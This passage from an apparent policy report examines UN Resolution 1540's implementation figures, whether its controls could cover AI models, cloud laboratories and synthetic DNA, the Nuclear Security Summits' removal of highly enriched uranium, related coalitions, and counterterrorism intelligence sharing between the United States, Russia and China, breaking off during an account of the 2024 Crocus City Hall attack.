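The most recent full measurement is the committee's 2022 comprehensive review, which the Stimson Center summarises. The chair's two 2025 briefings give later counts of paperwork, as does *Non-Proliferation* (2026) by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. The separate figures for each kind of weapon come from a background paper for the 2022 review, as quoted in a statement by the Biological Weapons Convention's support office, BWC ISU (2022).

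| What was counted | Result | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States that have filed a first report | 185 of 193 | March 2026 |
| First and later reports together | 539 | August 2025 |
| States with a national contact point | 157 | March 2026 |
| Voluntary action plans | 48, from 39 states | November 2025 |
| Possible measures on record, overall | 56% | 2022 |
| Nuclear measures | 61% | 2022 |
| Chemical measures | 58% | 2022 |
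| Biological measures | 50% | 2022 |

Nearly every state has filed a report, but often not much more. The 539 reports filed over 21 years average fewer than three per reporting state. The Council asked for first reports by October 2004, but eight states still hadn't sent one as of March 2026. Between the 2016 and 2022 reviews, the overall share of measures on record rose by about 6%. If that means six percentage points, filling the matrix would take another 44 years at the same pace, although a country with no nuclear industry doesn't need every nuclear measure.

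The gap between biological and other controls matters most for an AI-enabled attack. A likely reason for the gap is that large international organisations with inspectors and training programmes support chemical and nuclear controls, while the Biological Weapons Convention has only its support office, which Wuchte describes as having "almost no staff".

These figures also give little information about the countries with the weakest controls. An average of 50% could mean that every country has half of the biological measures, or that half the countries have all of them and the rest have none. The difference matters because a group looking for materials could target the countries with none. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office, reports that six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have enacted national export-control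 legislation. This is considerable progress, as the newsletter says, but all eleven have been required to control exports since 2004.

All these counts cover written laws and procedures, not their enforcement. The Stimson Center notes that the 56% figure is the share of fields in the matrix that contain an entry. A country that has passed a law but never trained customs officers to apply it scores the same as one that routinely enforces it.

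Nobody has a good measure of attacks prevented. Wuchte suggests judging the resolution by the apparent absence of weapons of mass destruction in the hands of non-state actors over 20 years. But Joseph Ballard, of the organisation that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, told the Council that the use of chemical weapons by non-state actors was "a chilling reality" (UN Security Council, *Non-proliferation of weapons of mass destruction*, 2017). Even for biological weapons, the absence of attacks doesn't show that the resolution worked, because few groups have tried to make such weapons, and those that did may have failed for lack of skill. If AI supplies some of that skill, controls that nobody has seriously tested will matter more.

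### Whether Resolution 1540 would reach AI

The resolution predates modern AI, but parts of it apply whatever tools an attacker uses. Someone who makes a biological weapon with a chatbot's help breaks laws that the resolution requires every state to have, and so does anyone who knowingly assists them. A developer that didn't know what its customer was doing would probably not be an accomplice. Whether a state must control the AI tools depends on the meaning of "related materials".

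To count as related material, an item must be material, equipment or technology that someone could use to design, develop, produce or use one of the three kinds of weapon or its means of delivery. It must also be covered by a relevant multilateral treaty or arrangement, or appear on a national control list.

In *New technologies and AI*, Punzi (2024) argues that dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful and harmful uses, seem to fall outside the resolution because its provisions concern items whose specific purpose is to spread weapons. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst read "related materials" as including dual-use goods, and the wording supports them, since the definition depends on what an item "could" do, not on what its maker intended. Punzi's reading does fit the narrower definition of "means of delivery", which would cover a drone specially designed to spread a disease agent, whether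 or not AI steered it, but not a general-purpose chatbot.

An AI model that can give real help in designing or producing a biological weapon meets the capability test, provided that "technology" includes software. Whether it meets the listing test is less clear, because the definition leaves open whose lists count. If any country's list were enough, one government could create duties for all the others by adding an entry to its own, and few states would accept that. Pakistan insisted in 2004 that lists drawn up by closed groups of exporting countries could not automatically apply to states outside those groups. The more natural reading is that a state must control what is on its own list or covered by an arrangement it has joined. On that reading, a government that has listed no AI models, and belongs to no arrangement that covers them, need not control them.

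Even for a model on such a list, the duties suit physical goods better than files. A developer can guard a model that it keeps on its own servers. Once it has published an open-weight model, governments can't account for the copies or stop them at a border, and many export laws exempt technology that is already public. A government could satisfy the resolution's wording and still allow the publication.

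A **cloud laboratory** is one that customers direct over the internet while robots carry out the work. If any of its machines are on control lists, the state must make sure the owner secures them. But a foreign customer who sends instructions and receives results has not exported or imported a machine. The resolution mentions only services connected with exports, such as financing and transport, and it contains no clear duty to check who a laboratory's remote customers are.

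The resolution applies more directly to an order for synthetic DNA, because DNA is a material. The Australia Group, an informal body whose members coordinate export controls on chemical and biological items, lists genetic material from certain pathogens, so its members should control exports of that material. Neither China nor Russia belongs to the group, so their duties depend mainly on their own lists. Export controls don't cover a sale within one country. The duty to account for and secure listed items "in production, use, storage or transport" could justify a law that makes suppliers screen their customers, but a government without such a law could plausibly claim to have complied.

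A cyber attack falls outside Resolution 1540 however many people it kills, because the resolution covers only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Resolution 1373 would fill part of the gap because it applies to terrorist acts by any method. States would already have to freeze the attackers' funds, deny them shelter and help with the investigation. But the resolution doesn't define terrorism, so a government that wanted to protect the attackers could call them criminals or activists.

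The Council could bring AI within Resolution 1540 by adopting a new resolution, and individual states could cover it domestically by adding models or services to their control lists. So far the Council has only called on states, in Resolution 2325 (2016), to take account of rapid advances in science and technology when carrying out their duties. Wuchte thinks the 1540 Committee should consider extending trade controls to AI, but reports that it has been reluctant to discuss the idea. The current version of the committee's matrix dates from 2017.

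Most of the work on AI has therefore taken place outside the committee. In September 2025, British officials and academics started a project with the UN's disarmament office on new technology and the resolution (UNODA, *1540 TechHorizon Launched*, 2025). In March 2026, Japan and the Philippines held a forum on export controls that covered AI, biotechnology and semiconductors. Both are useful for sharing knowledge, but neither can make binding rules.

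### Whether the Council could do it again

The Stimson Center wrote in 2024 that it was hard to imagine such unified action today. The Council's handling of Resolution 1540 mostly supports that view, although its members have always agreed on the aim.

In November 2022, nine months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council unanimously extended the committee's mandate by ten years, and Russia co-sponsored the text. But according to the meeting record, United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of Committee Monitoring Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Weapons* (2022), the British and American representatives complained that one member, which they didn't name, had blocked stronger terms. Britain had wanted the committee to do more about the financing of weapons programmes.

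By August 2025 the 1540 Committee was struggling to function and had failed to adopt a work programme for the year. At a Council meeting that month, recorded in the United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*, the American representative accused Russia of keeping the committee's experts away from events, especially those with Western sponsors or on sensitive topics such as the development of synthetic pathogens. He also accused China of holding up the programme by spreading a false story about how export controls affect trade, an accusation China rejected.

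Russia and China would still have reasons to object after an attack. Russia's representative told the meeting that it was unacceptable to load the committee with functions and topics that were not its own, such as counterterrorism, digital development and information security. An AI resolution would involve all three. China's representative called for an end to restrictions on developing countries' peaceful use of technology. The United States restricts exports of advanced computer chips to China, so China would have good reason to suspect that a binding rule on AI exports would give those controls the Council's approval. Pakistan, also on the Council, warned that export-control groups must not become cartels. Algeria thought AI had increased the danger of misuse by non-state actors, but wanted to balance preventing it against peaceful uses of technology. Many developing countries would probably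 share these concerns.

The committee's situation had improved somewhat by March 2026. It had agreed on a work programme and approved its first voluntary guide on export controls, although a year earlier Wuchte had described Russian resistance to any such guides. In *1540er*, UNODA reports that all Council members underlined the resolution's continuing relevance. But the committee had only six of its nine experts, and it had no chair because the members were still arguing over who should lead the Council's committees. The British diplomat Jennifer MacNaughtan, in *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, welcomed the agreement on the programme but warned that such consensus "cannot be taken for granted". Four days before the Council's meeting on the resolution, Russia had forced a vote on whether the Council could discuss the committee on Iran sanctions. Security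 Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) records that the discussion went ahead with 11 votes in favour. Permanent members cannot veto procedural decisions, but they could veto a new resolution.

The General Assembly can act without facing a veto, but its resolutions on terrorism do not require states to change their laws. Its Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy, which members adopted by consensus in 2006, was due for its ninth review in 2026. Members can address AI in such a text, but because it would not bind them, their agreement would be weak evidence that the Security Council could agree on obligations.

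However, this record comes from quiet years, so it may understate what the Council could do after an attack. The Council passed Resolution 1373 in 17 days because thousands of people had just died, whereas the permanent members spent more than four months on the draft of Resolution 1540, which anticipated an attack that had not happened. If a group with no ties to any state killed many people with a biological weapon, the Council could well pass another unanimous Chapter VII resolution within weeks. The resolution would most likely order states to criminalise the use of AI to make such weapons, cut off the group's money and report to a committee. It would probably let each government choose its own controls, because Russia and China have long insisted that implementation is a matter for each state.

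An order to restrict AI models, screen laboratories' customers or admit inspectors would be much harder to pass, because it would affect the great powers' industries and secrets. Even the weaker resolution might not pass if there were evidence that a permanent member or its ally had helped the attackers. The next scheduled chance to change the rules is the committee's comprehensive review, which it must complete by December 2027.

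## The Nuclear Security Summits and other voluntary coalitions

Resolution 1540 binds every state but lets each government decide what adequate security means. The Nuclear Security Summits instead relied on specific promises that were not legally binding. Leaders of about 50 countries met four times between 2010 and 2016 to help keep terrorists from getting fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that a nuclear weapon needs. Producing either takes large industrial plants, so a terrorist group would almost certainly have to steal or buy it.

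In Prague in April 2009, President Barack Obama proposed the first summit and set a goal of securing all the world's vulnerable nuclear material within four years. The summit took place in April 2010, more than eight years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. No terrorist had ever set off a nuclear weapon, so the summits are evidence of what governments will do before the first attack of a particular kind.

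The September 11 attacks seem to have sped up nuclear security work that was already under way. Tobey (2016), in *Descending From the Summit*, recounts that the United States had been paying to secure former Soviet weapons and materials since the early 1990s, and that President George W. Bush doubled the budgets for such work after the attacks. By the end of 2008, the American programmes had completed security upgrades at 148 Russian sites. It took a new president, however, to turn this work into a meeting of world leaders.

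### How the summits worked

The first summit, in Washington, drew 47 countries, 38 of which sent their head of state or government. Summits followed in Seoul (2012), The Hague (2014) and Washington again (2016). That many leaders could not negotiate details in two days, so officials known as sherpas did most of the work beforehand. Each summit issued a joint communiqué, which was kept general because every country had to accept the wording.

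Individual countries made specific pledges called "house gifts", for example to convert a research reactor so that it no longer needed weapons-usable fuel. From 2012, groups of countries also made joint ones, called "gift baskets", on subjects such as guarding against disloyal employees. A government that disliked a gift basket could ignore it but couldn't block it. At the next summit, countries reported their progress on earlier pledges.

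Gary Samore, who managed the summits in Obama's first term, told Tobey that their main value was as an "action forcing event". Many projects had been waiting only for final approval, and leaders about to meet Obama wanted something to announce. Obama's popularity helped a good deal. In 24 countries that the Pew Research Center surveyed, the share of people who trusted the American president to do the right thing in world affairs rose by an average of 38 percentage points between 2008 and 2009.

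Tobey also argues that nuclear security suits voluntary pledges because a country loses little by acting first. A country that cuts its arsenal or carbon emissions alone may fall behind its competitors, but securing its uranium better makes it safer whatever others do. This also protects its neighbours, since thieves could use stolen uranium anywhere. Free-riding is therefore less of a problem than it is for attacks on a terrorist group, though the weakest-link problem remains.

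### What they achieved

By Tobey's count, 13 countries and Taiwan gave up all their highly enriched uranium during the summit years, and more than three tonnes of fissile material went to secure storage in the United States or Russia. Other counts differ, probably because they use different dates or include different materials. *A New Era for Nuclear Security* (Malin and Roth, 2016) calls Argentina the 18th state to clear out its weapons-usable material since the process began. *The controversial legacy of the Nuclear Security Summit* (Matchett, 2018) puts the amount removed from civilian use at more than 1,500 kg. The largest single removal took over 500 kg of uranium and plutonium out of Japan.

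The summits also helped bring a binding treaty amendment into force. The 2005 amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material requires its members to protect nuclear material and facilities on their own territory. According to the *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report* (2016) by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, summit countries pressed others to join until the amendment reached the 102 ratifications it needed. It took effect in May 2016. Ten years later, 47 countries still had not ratified it, according to the *2026 NTI Nuclear Security Index* (2026).

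It is harder to say how much of this would have happened without the summits. American programmes had moved nearly two tonnes of fissile material to safe storage before Obama took office. Conversions of research reactors slowed from 18 in the five years before 2009 to 9 in the following five, though some of the remaining reactors were technically harder to convert. The summits probably made the most difference where the obstacle was political.

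### How Ukraine gave up its uranium

Ukraine inherited research reactors from the Soviet Union, along with 234 kg of highly enriched uranium, enough for several weapons. Pomper (2016), in *Nuclear Materials*, writes that the United States tried for nearly two decades to get the uranium removed, and overcame the last political obstacles by making removal a condition of attending the summits. The timing supports this account. *Ukraine pledged to remove all HEU by 2012* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2010) reports that Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council approved the removal on 6 April 2010, shortly before the president travelled to Washington. But Viktor Yanukovych had become president only that February, so the change of government may also have mattered.

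The removal took six operations over two years. The table follows the White House's *Ukraine Highly Enriched Uranium Removal* (2012), whose rounded figures add up to 235 kg.

| Date | Origin | Highly enriched uranium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2010 | Kyiv Institute for Nuclear Research | 56 kg, in spent fuel |
| December 2010 | Kharkiv Institute of Physics and Technology | 16 kg, unused |
| December 2010 | Sevastopol University | 25 kg, unused |
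| December 2010 | Kyiv Institute for Nuclear Research | 10 kg, unused |
| By March 2012 | The two remaining sites | 128 kg |

All of it was bound for Russia, which was to dilute it into low-enriched uranium, which cannot be used in a weapon. In exchange, the United States supplied replacement fuel and agreed to build a research facility in Kharkiv that would produce neutrons for experiments and medical isotopes. Britain paid part of the cost of the removal. The final 19 kg left by rail just before the Seoul summit. An American official said in The Moscow Times' *Last Enriched Uranium Rumbles Out of Ukraine* that this load alone was enough for one nuclear weapon.

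The two governments' agreement let Ukraine keep a small amount of highly enriched uranium for research, though both described the removal as complete. *Small amount of HEU remained in Ukraine* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2012) estimates this amount at tens or a few hundred grams.

Two years later, Russian troops intervened in Crimea, where Sevastopol is located. If the uranium had still been in Ukraine, some of it would have been in territory Russia seized, and the rest might have given Kyiv the option of building a weapon. Russia and the United States had moved it together, which shows that rivals can cooperate on a narrow task that serves both, even when their wider relations are about to collapse.

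However, the method worked only with governments that had a reason to cooperate. Ukraine wanted good relations with Washington and could exchange its uranium for something more useful. South Africa and Belarus still held hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 2016. A summit invitation also gives no leverage over a government that does not want to attend.

### What the summits left out

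About 83% of the world's fissile material belongs to military programmes, and the summits did little about it. Tobey cites estimates of 1,366 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 507 tonnes of plutonium worldwide, so the three tonnes moved during the summit years were less than 0.2% of the total. That percentage understates the achievement, because a terrorist group would need only tens of kilograms and some of the civilian sites had poor security. Still, nobody outside the military programmes could tell how well they guarded their own material.

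The Nuclear Threat Initiative proposed a joint statement that asked countries with military stocks of nuclear material only to affirm the importance of securing them and describe how they were doing so, but several refused to sign. Gill (2020), in *Coming Full Circle*, adds that Switzerland openly pushed for the summits to cover all nuclear material and the United States quietly sought a joint pledge, or "gift basket", among nuclear-armed states, but both efforts failed.

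Many of the pledges were also vague. *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Bunn, 2016) found that many of the 2016 gift baskets had few specifics or deadlines. At that summit, countries also adopted action plans for five international bodies, including the UN and Interpol, which were meant to continue the summits' work. Pomper thinks the plans committed governments to very little.

Belgium's record suggests that an attack can prompt a state to tighten security when summits have not. Belgium had attended all three summits held by then, but it moved to put armed guards at its nuclear sites only after the November 2015 attacks in Paris, which had nothing to do with nuclear material. Even then, Malin and Roth counted at least six other countries whose nuclear facilities had no armed guards.

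Russia boycotted the 2016 summit. Its foreign ministry complained that the organisers had suppressed dissenting views and interfered in the work of international organisations, and said that the summits' political agenda "has been exhausted". Tobey thinks Russia very likely also stayed away because of the sanctions and recriminations that followed its use of force in Ukraine and Syria, and because of Obama's poor relationship with Vladimir Putin. The summits had depended on Obama's personal appeal, which did not work on Putin. Without Russia, the remaining countries could do nothing about Russia's stock of fissile material, the largest in the world.

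China, by contrast, joined a pledge in 2016, eventually signed by 38 countries, to follow international guidance on nuclear security and let outside experts review its arrangements. It also opened a training centre built with American help and agreed to yearly talks with the United States on nuclear terrorism. Rivalry between great powers doesn't always prevent this kind of cooperation, at least when the rivalry is as mild as it was between the United States and China at the time.

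### Whether keeping countries out did harm

American officials first wanted a summit of 20 to 25 countries. Samore told Matchett that the aim was to focus on "the countries that really count", and that large meetings were less efficient. The participating countries estimated that they held almost 98% of the world's nuclear material. A larger meeting might also have given opponents more chances to delay the communiqué, which was already difficult to agree on. CSIS's *Lessons from the Nuclear Security Summit* says that demands for stronger language on disarmament prevented consensus on the 2012 text until the last few days.

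Countries left out of the summits resented it. After the summits, members offered several gift baskets to all states through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body in Vienna that promotes and inspects the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Matchett found that only one of the three major pledges had gained a signature from any country outside the summits. Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador in Vienna, said in 2016 that diplomats there could not mention the summits without an objection from some delegation outside the "club". Norway presented its 2018 conference on reducing the use of highly enriched uranium as separate from the summits.

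Matchett concludes that excluding countries did more harm than good. Gift baskets did not need unanimity, so extra members could not have blocked them. Laura Holgate, another American official who worked on the summits, estimated that open invitations would have brought in only about ten more countries. A meeting of 63 would probably not have been much slower than one of 53.

Part of Matchett's evidence is weaker. Developing countries that attended, such as Egypt and Brazil, mostly avoided strong criticism, while those left out, including Iran and Cuba, led it. But Iran and Cuba had long-standing quarrels with the United States and might have criticized the summits even if invited. Matchett also doesn't address Ukraine, which would have had less reason to give up its uranium if Washington had let any country attend.

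Organisers could keep most of this leverage by admitting any country that meets a published condition, such as setting a date for removing its nuclear material. Under such a rule, Bulgaria and Portugal, which Washington left out for no obvious reason, could have joined. Small groups probably move faster at the start, but turning away countries that are willing to make the pledges seems a mistake if the pledges are meant to spread later.

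### Two coalitions with different leaders

The United States also led a looser coalition against trafficking. In late 2002 it had failed to stop North Korean missiles from reaching Yemen on a ship that flew no flag. The following year it launched the Proliferation Security Initiative with ten other countries. According to the Arms Control Association's *Proliferation Security Initiative*, members agree to use their existing laws to stop and search shipments that may contain materials for weapons of mass destruction, and to share information about them, without taking on new legal duties. Some also sign agreements that let others board their ships quickly. A group of experts from 21 countries plans joint exercises.

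The United States had wanted Resolution 1540 to authorise such searches, but dropped the idea after some Security Council members objected. The coalition therefore let willing countries go further than the Council would. By November 2024, 116 countries had endorsed it, according to the Proliferation Security Initiative's *Endorsing States List* (2024). Endorsement requires little of a country, however, and only 26 took part in the December 2025 exercise in Japan. Because governments rarely publicise the shipments they stop, outsiders can't judge how well the coalition works.

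China has never joined the Proliferation Security Initiative. Russia joined in 2004 but suspended its participation in 2022, as *Five more African countries join Proliferation Security Initiative* (TASS, Russia's state news agency) reports, and the coalition continued without it.

Presidents Bush and Putin announced the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism in July 2006. Their governments chaired it together, so new members needed the approval of both. Thirteen countries, including China, attended the first meeting, and membership later grew to about 90. In one exercise, Kazakhstan and eight other member states simulated a terrorist seizure of a nuclear plant.

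This partnership survived the crisis of 2014. Russia ended most of its direct nuclear security work with the United States late that year, but in June 2015 the Global Initiative's members chose the two countries as chairs until 2019. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism (GICNT)* also records that in March 2016, a week before the summit it boycotted, Russia joined the United States and seven other governments in a statement on the initiative's progress. Putin sent the initiative's members a supportive message as late as 2019. Shared leadership, technical work and low publicity seem to have protected the partnership from the quarrel that drove Russia away from the summits.

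The Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism paused all official meetings after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The United States and Romania then set up a replacement, the Global Forum to Prevent Radiological and Nuclear Terrorism. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *5 Data Points You Should Know from the 2026 NTI Index* (2026) reports that 63 of the countries the index covers have joined, but Russia, China and India have not. The United States and Russia, which chaired the earlier initiative, hold 79% of the world's weapons-usable material, and both have suspended international cooperation on securing it. *'No winners in nuclear war'* (Hilotin, 2026) reports that Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, which is still far short of practical cooperation.

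A coalition led by one state can continue after a rival leaves. When rivals lead a coalition together, both have a reason to stay, and it can last through a fairly serious crisis, but it stops when they can no longer work together at all.

### What carries over to biology and AI

Fissile material is scarce and hard to make, and officials can weigh it. Once all of it has left a country, nobody can steal any there. Genetic sequences and AI model parameters are information. If ten countries each hold a copy of a file and nine delete theirs, anyone who can reach the tenth copy can still get the whole file.

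Living pathogens fall in between. A laboratory can lock up or destroy its samples, but it can also grow more, so a count of vials is of little use. If a pathogen's genetic sequence is public, someone may still be able to remake it after the samples are destroyed.

| | Fissile material | Pathogens and genetic sequences | AI models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who holds it | About 50 countries and areas have the material or nuclear facilities | Laboratories in most countries hold samples, and many sequences are public | A few companies hold the most capable models, and anyone can hold an open-weight one |
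| What removal from one country achieves | Thieves have one place fewer to try | Fewer samples to steal, but others can grow or remake them | Almost nothing once a model is public |
| What outsiders can check | The weight and destination of a shipment | Whether laboratories guard samples and suppliers screen orders | Whether a developer guards and tests a model before release |
| What acting first costs | Little | Suppliers that screen may lose some orders | Developers that hold back a model may lose users to rivals |

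Removal, which produced the summits' clearest results, is therefore the part of their work that carries over least to AI. It has a close equivalent for AI models only before publication, when a developer still controls every copy. Border searches have the same limit. Members of the Proliferation Security Initiative recognised this in a 2023 statement, quoted in AIDN's *APER Joint Statement*, which called for work on "intangible technology transfers", where there are no physical goods for customs officers to seize.

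Tobey's point that a country loses little by acting first also applies to only some AI measures. Protecting an unpublished model from theft is in the developer's own interest, much as guarding uranium is in a country's. Refusing to publish a model, or making it less capable, is more like one country cutting its carbon emissions alone, because a foreign competitor may take the business. Voluntary pledges could work fairly well for preventing theft, but pledges to withhold or weaken models are unlikely to last long unless the main competitors make them together.

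The summits' procedures transfer best to other subjects. These include a date on which leaders must appear with something to announce, joint pledges ("gift baskets") that unwilling countries can't block, and public reports on whether governments kept their pledges. Egel (2016), in *The Nuclear Security Summits*, points out that the Global Health Security Agenda, an international effort to prepare for epidemics, has already adopted gift baskets under the name "action packages", and that countries used a similar approach for their pledges at the 2015 Paris climate conference. Egel also questions whether such pledges keep getting stronger or mostly collect easy gains.

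For biology, the easy gains could still be worth having. Countries could promise to make suppliers of synthetic DNA screen orders and customers by a certain date, and richer countries could pay for the software and training others need, as the United States paid for Ukraine's replacement fuel. Inspectors could place test orders to see whether the screening works. Because anyone can order from abroad, the pledge would be much more useful if it covered nearly all suppliers, which is a strong reason not to restrict invitations as the summits did.

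For AI, a small group of states would cover most of the companies that build the most capable models, but it would have to include both the United States and China. Each would probably refuse to let the other's experts inspect its leading companies' models, as the nuclear powers did with their military stocks. They could more easily promise to warn other governments of attempted misuse, and to make developers protect unpublished models and test before release whether models help users make biological weapons.

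An attack would remove the summits' main difficulty, which was getting leaders to care about a danger that had never materialised. But it would not make China attend a meeting that looked like an American project. Washington and Beijing would both be more likely to attend a meeting they called together, though either could then halt the whole process, as happened to the Global Initiative in 2022.

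## Intelligence and police cooperation between rival powers

A warning about a terrorist plot can give away more secrets than a pledge to guard uranium, because it can reveal whose telephone the sender has tapped or who its informants are. Rival powers nevertheless shared intelligence on terrorism after 11 September 2001, and the United States was still warning Russia of attacks in 2024, two years into the full-scale war in Ukraine.

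### What Russia offered in 2001 and what it wanted

Russia and the United States already had a common enemy in Afghanistan. The Taliban government sheltered al-Qaida, and Russia was arming the Taliban's main opponents, the Northern Alliance. In December 2000 the two countries sponsored a Security Council resolution that banned arms sales to the Taliban, and China abstained from the vote.

President Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to call the White House after the September 11 attacks. On 24 September he announced on television that Russia would share intelligence on terrorists' bases and whereabouts, open its airspace to humanitarian flights, send more weapons to the Northern Alliance and, if necessary, join search-and-rescue operations. He also accepted that Central Asian governments might offer their airfields, although his defence minister had ruled out a NATO presence there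 ten days earlier. By the end of the year, American forces were using bases in Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan.

Russia gave up less than this suggests. Uzbekistan's president wanted the Americans there, and Putin could not easily have stopped him. The United States was also about to overthrow a government that Russia had opposed for years, and Russia would have to contribute little.

In the same speech, Putin said that events in Chechnya could not be separated from the fight against international terrorism. Russia had been fighting its second war against Chechen separatists since 1999, and Western governments had criticised its bombing of towns and the disappearance of civilians. Two days later the White House called on Chechen leaders to cut all ties with al-Qaida. The Bush administration still criticised Russian abuses, but more quietly, and in February 2003 it designated three Chechen groups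 as terrorist organisations.

### China and the East Turkestan Islamic Movement

Relations between the United States and China were poor in early 2001, and that April an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, killing the Chinese pilot. After the September 11 attacks, China voted for the UN Security Council's resolutions, tightened control of its short border with Afghanistan and began regular counterterrorism talks with the United States. It also let the FBI open an office in Beijing. But China offered no bases, and it did not welcome the new presence of American forces in Central Asia, near its western border.

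China wanted other governments to treat its campaign against Uyghur separatists in Xinjiang as part of the war on terrorism. The Uyghurs are mostly Muslim, and many resent Chinese rule. In October 2001, President George W. Bush said in Shanghai that governments must not use the war on terrorism as an excuse to persecute minorities. In January 2002, China published a report blaming "East Turkistan" forces for more than 200 attacks and 162 deaths since 1990.

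In August 2002 the United States designated the East Turkestan Islamic Movement (ETIM), a small group, as a terrorist organization. The UN Security Council added ETIM to its sanctions list on 11 September 2002, at the request of the United States, China, Afghanistan and Kyrgyzstan. American officials said the group had planned to attack the US embassy in Kyrgyzstan. But they also blamed ETIM for all the violence that a Chinese report had attributed to several groups, which made ETIM look far more dangerous than the evidence showed.

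The designation came a day after China issued new controls on missile exports, which Washington had long demanded, and while Washington was seeking support over Iraq. The timing suggests that the two governments made a bargain, but does not prove it.

Cooperation had limits even then. The United States let Chinese officials question Uyghur prisoners at Guantánamo Bay in 2002, but refused to send the prisoners to China because it feared they would be tortured there. The United States spent years finding other countries to take them, and the last three left for Slovakia in 2013. It did return seven Russian prisoners to Russia in 2004, and some later said Russian police had mistreated them.

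In 2020, after China had detained very large numbers of Uyghurs in camps, the United States removed ETIM from a list used to bar terrorists' supporters from entering the country. It said there had been no credible evidence for more than a decade that the group still existed, but in 2018 American aircraft had bombed camps in Afghanistan that US commanders linked to ETIM. Politics seems to have affected both the listing and the removal.

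The group is still on the Security Council's list. China's envoy Sun Lei called on Syria and Afghanistan to combat the group at the Council's September 2026 meeting on terrorism, according to *China calls for solidarity, cooperation to fight terrorism* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua.

### How cooperation with Russia declined

In December 2001, less than three months after Putin offered help, Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles, and Putin had wanted to keep it. He called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia, and in May 2002 the two presidents signed a new treaty on nuclear warheads. The withdrawal did not end cooperation, though many Russian officials came to see it as a poor return for their help.

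The American-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003, which Russia opposed, did more damage to cooperation. Britain and the United States also granted asylum to Chechen separatist politicians whom Moscow called terrorists. In September 2004, militants seized a school in Beslan, in southern Russia, and more than 330 people died. Putin said afterwards, without naming any country, that some people wanted to tear off a piece of Russia and that others were helping them because they still saw a nuclear-armed Russia as a threat.

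Practical cooperation between Russia and the United States recovered when both needed it. Russia wanted the Taliban contained, and in 2009, a year after its war with Georgia, it began letting the United States fly troops and weapons to Afghanistan through Russian airspace. A joint working group on counterterrorism also met regularly.

The larger break came in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. The United States suspended the commission that included the working group, NATO ended practical cooperation with Russia, and in 2015 Russia closed its supply route to Afghanistan. American and Russian intelligence services kept some contact.

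### Who counts as a terrorist

UN members have been negotiating a general treaty on terrorism since the 1990s, but still disagree on whether its definition should cover regular armed forces and groups resisting foreign occupation. At the September 2026 meeting, the representative of the Democratic Republic of the Congo said that the lack of a definition still hampered cooperation, according to Channel Africa's *Terrorists turn global innovations into weapons, UN warns*. She said states should be able to "agree on what it is that we're fighting".

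China groups terrorism with separatism and religious extremism as the "three forces". It signed a convention against all three with Russia and four Central Asian states in June 2001, before the September 11 attacks. Xinhua's *China calls for effective governance of emerging technologies to fight terrorism* (2026) reports that Sun, speaking for China, urged states to keep new technologies, including AI, away from all three. If a rule on sharing AI companies' records used that wording, China could cite it when asking an American company for a Uyghur activist's chatbot messages.

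Russia also prefers broad terms. When the Council negotiated a statement on terrorism in January 2025, Russia tried to remove "violent" from references to violent extremism, according to Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2025). Other members objected, and the final text did not mention extremism at all. The word matters because Russian courts have banned the Jehovah's Witnesses and the opposition leader Alexei Navalny's organisation as extremist.

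Governments also accuse each other of applying the term selectively. During talks on a UN Security Council statement in December 2022, China, India and Russia supported a call for states to denounce "double standards". According to Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2022), several European members found the phrase too vague, and the Council instead asked states to summon the political will to denounce all terrorism. The Council used almost the same words in 2025, as the United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Presidential Statement Reaffirming that Acts of Terrorism Constitute among* (2025) shows.

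The United States, Russia and China disagree much less about the Islamic State and al-Qaida, which all three treat as terrorists. Disagreement would matter more if the attackers fought for a national cause that some governments support. In February 2026, for example, Pakistan asked the UN Security Council to add the separatist Balochistan Liberation Army to the sanctions list for al-Qaida and the Islamic State. The United States already considers the Baloch group terrorist, but that alone does not qualify it for a list limited to those two organisations and their associates.

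### The Crocus City Hall attack

The best recent test of cooperation came in early March 2024, when American intelligence learned that the Islamic State, which both the United States and Russia had fought, was planning an attack in Moscow. The United States told the Russian authorities privately. On 7 March its embassy in Moscow also warned publicly that extremists had "imminent plans" to attack large gatherings, including concerts, and advised Americans to avoid crowds for the next 48 hours. American officials later told *The Washington Post* that the United States had privately identified Crocus City Hall, a concert venue just outside the city, to the Russians as a possible target.

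The Russian authorities did not entirely ignore the danger. On 7 March the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, said that it had stopped an Islamic State cell from attacking a Moscow synagogue. Some officials may have thought they had stopped the plot. On 19 March, two days after a presidential election ended, Putin told FSB leaders that the Western warnings were provocative and resembled blackmail intended to frighten Russians.

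Three days later, four gunmen entered Crocus City Hall before a rock concert, shot at the audience and set the building on fire. They killed nearly 150 people and injured more than 500. The Islamic State claimed the attack that evening and soon released video filmed by the attackers. American officials attributed the attack to the group's Afghan branch, Islamic State Khorasan, which had bombed the Russian embassy in Kabul in 2022.

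The members of the Security Council, including the United States, Britain and France, condemned the attack the same day. On 23 March, Putin said that Russian forces had caught the four gunmen, all citizens of Tajikistan, as they headed for Ukraine, where someone had prepared a "window" for them to cross the border. He did not mention the Islamic State. Two days later he acknowledged that radical Islamists had carried out the attack, but asked who had ordered it. Alexander Bortnikov, the head of the FSB, then accused Ukraine, the United States and Britain of involvement.

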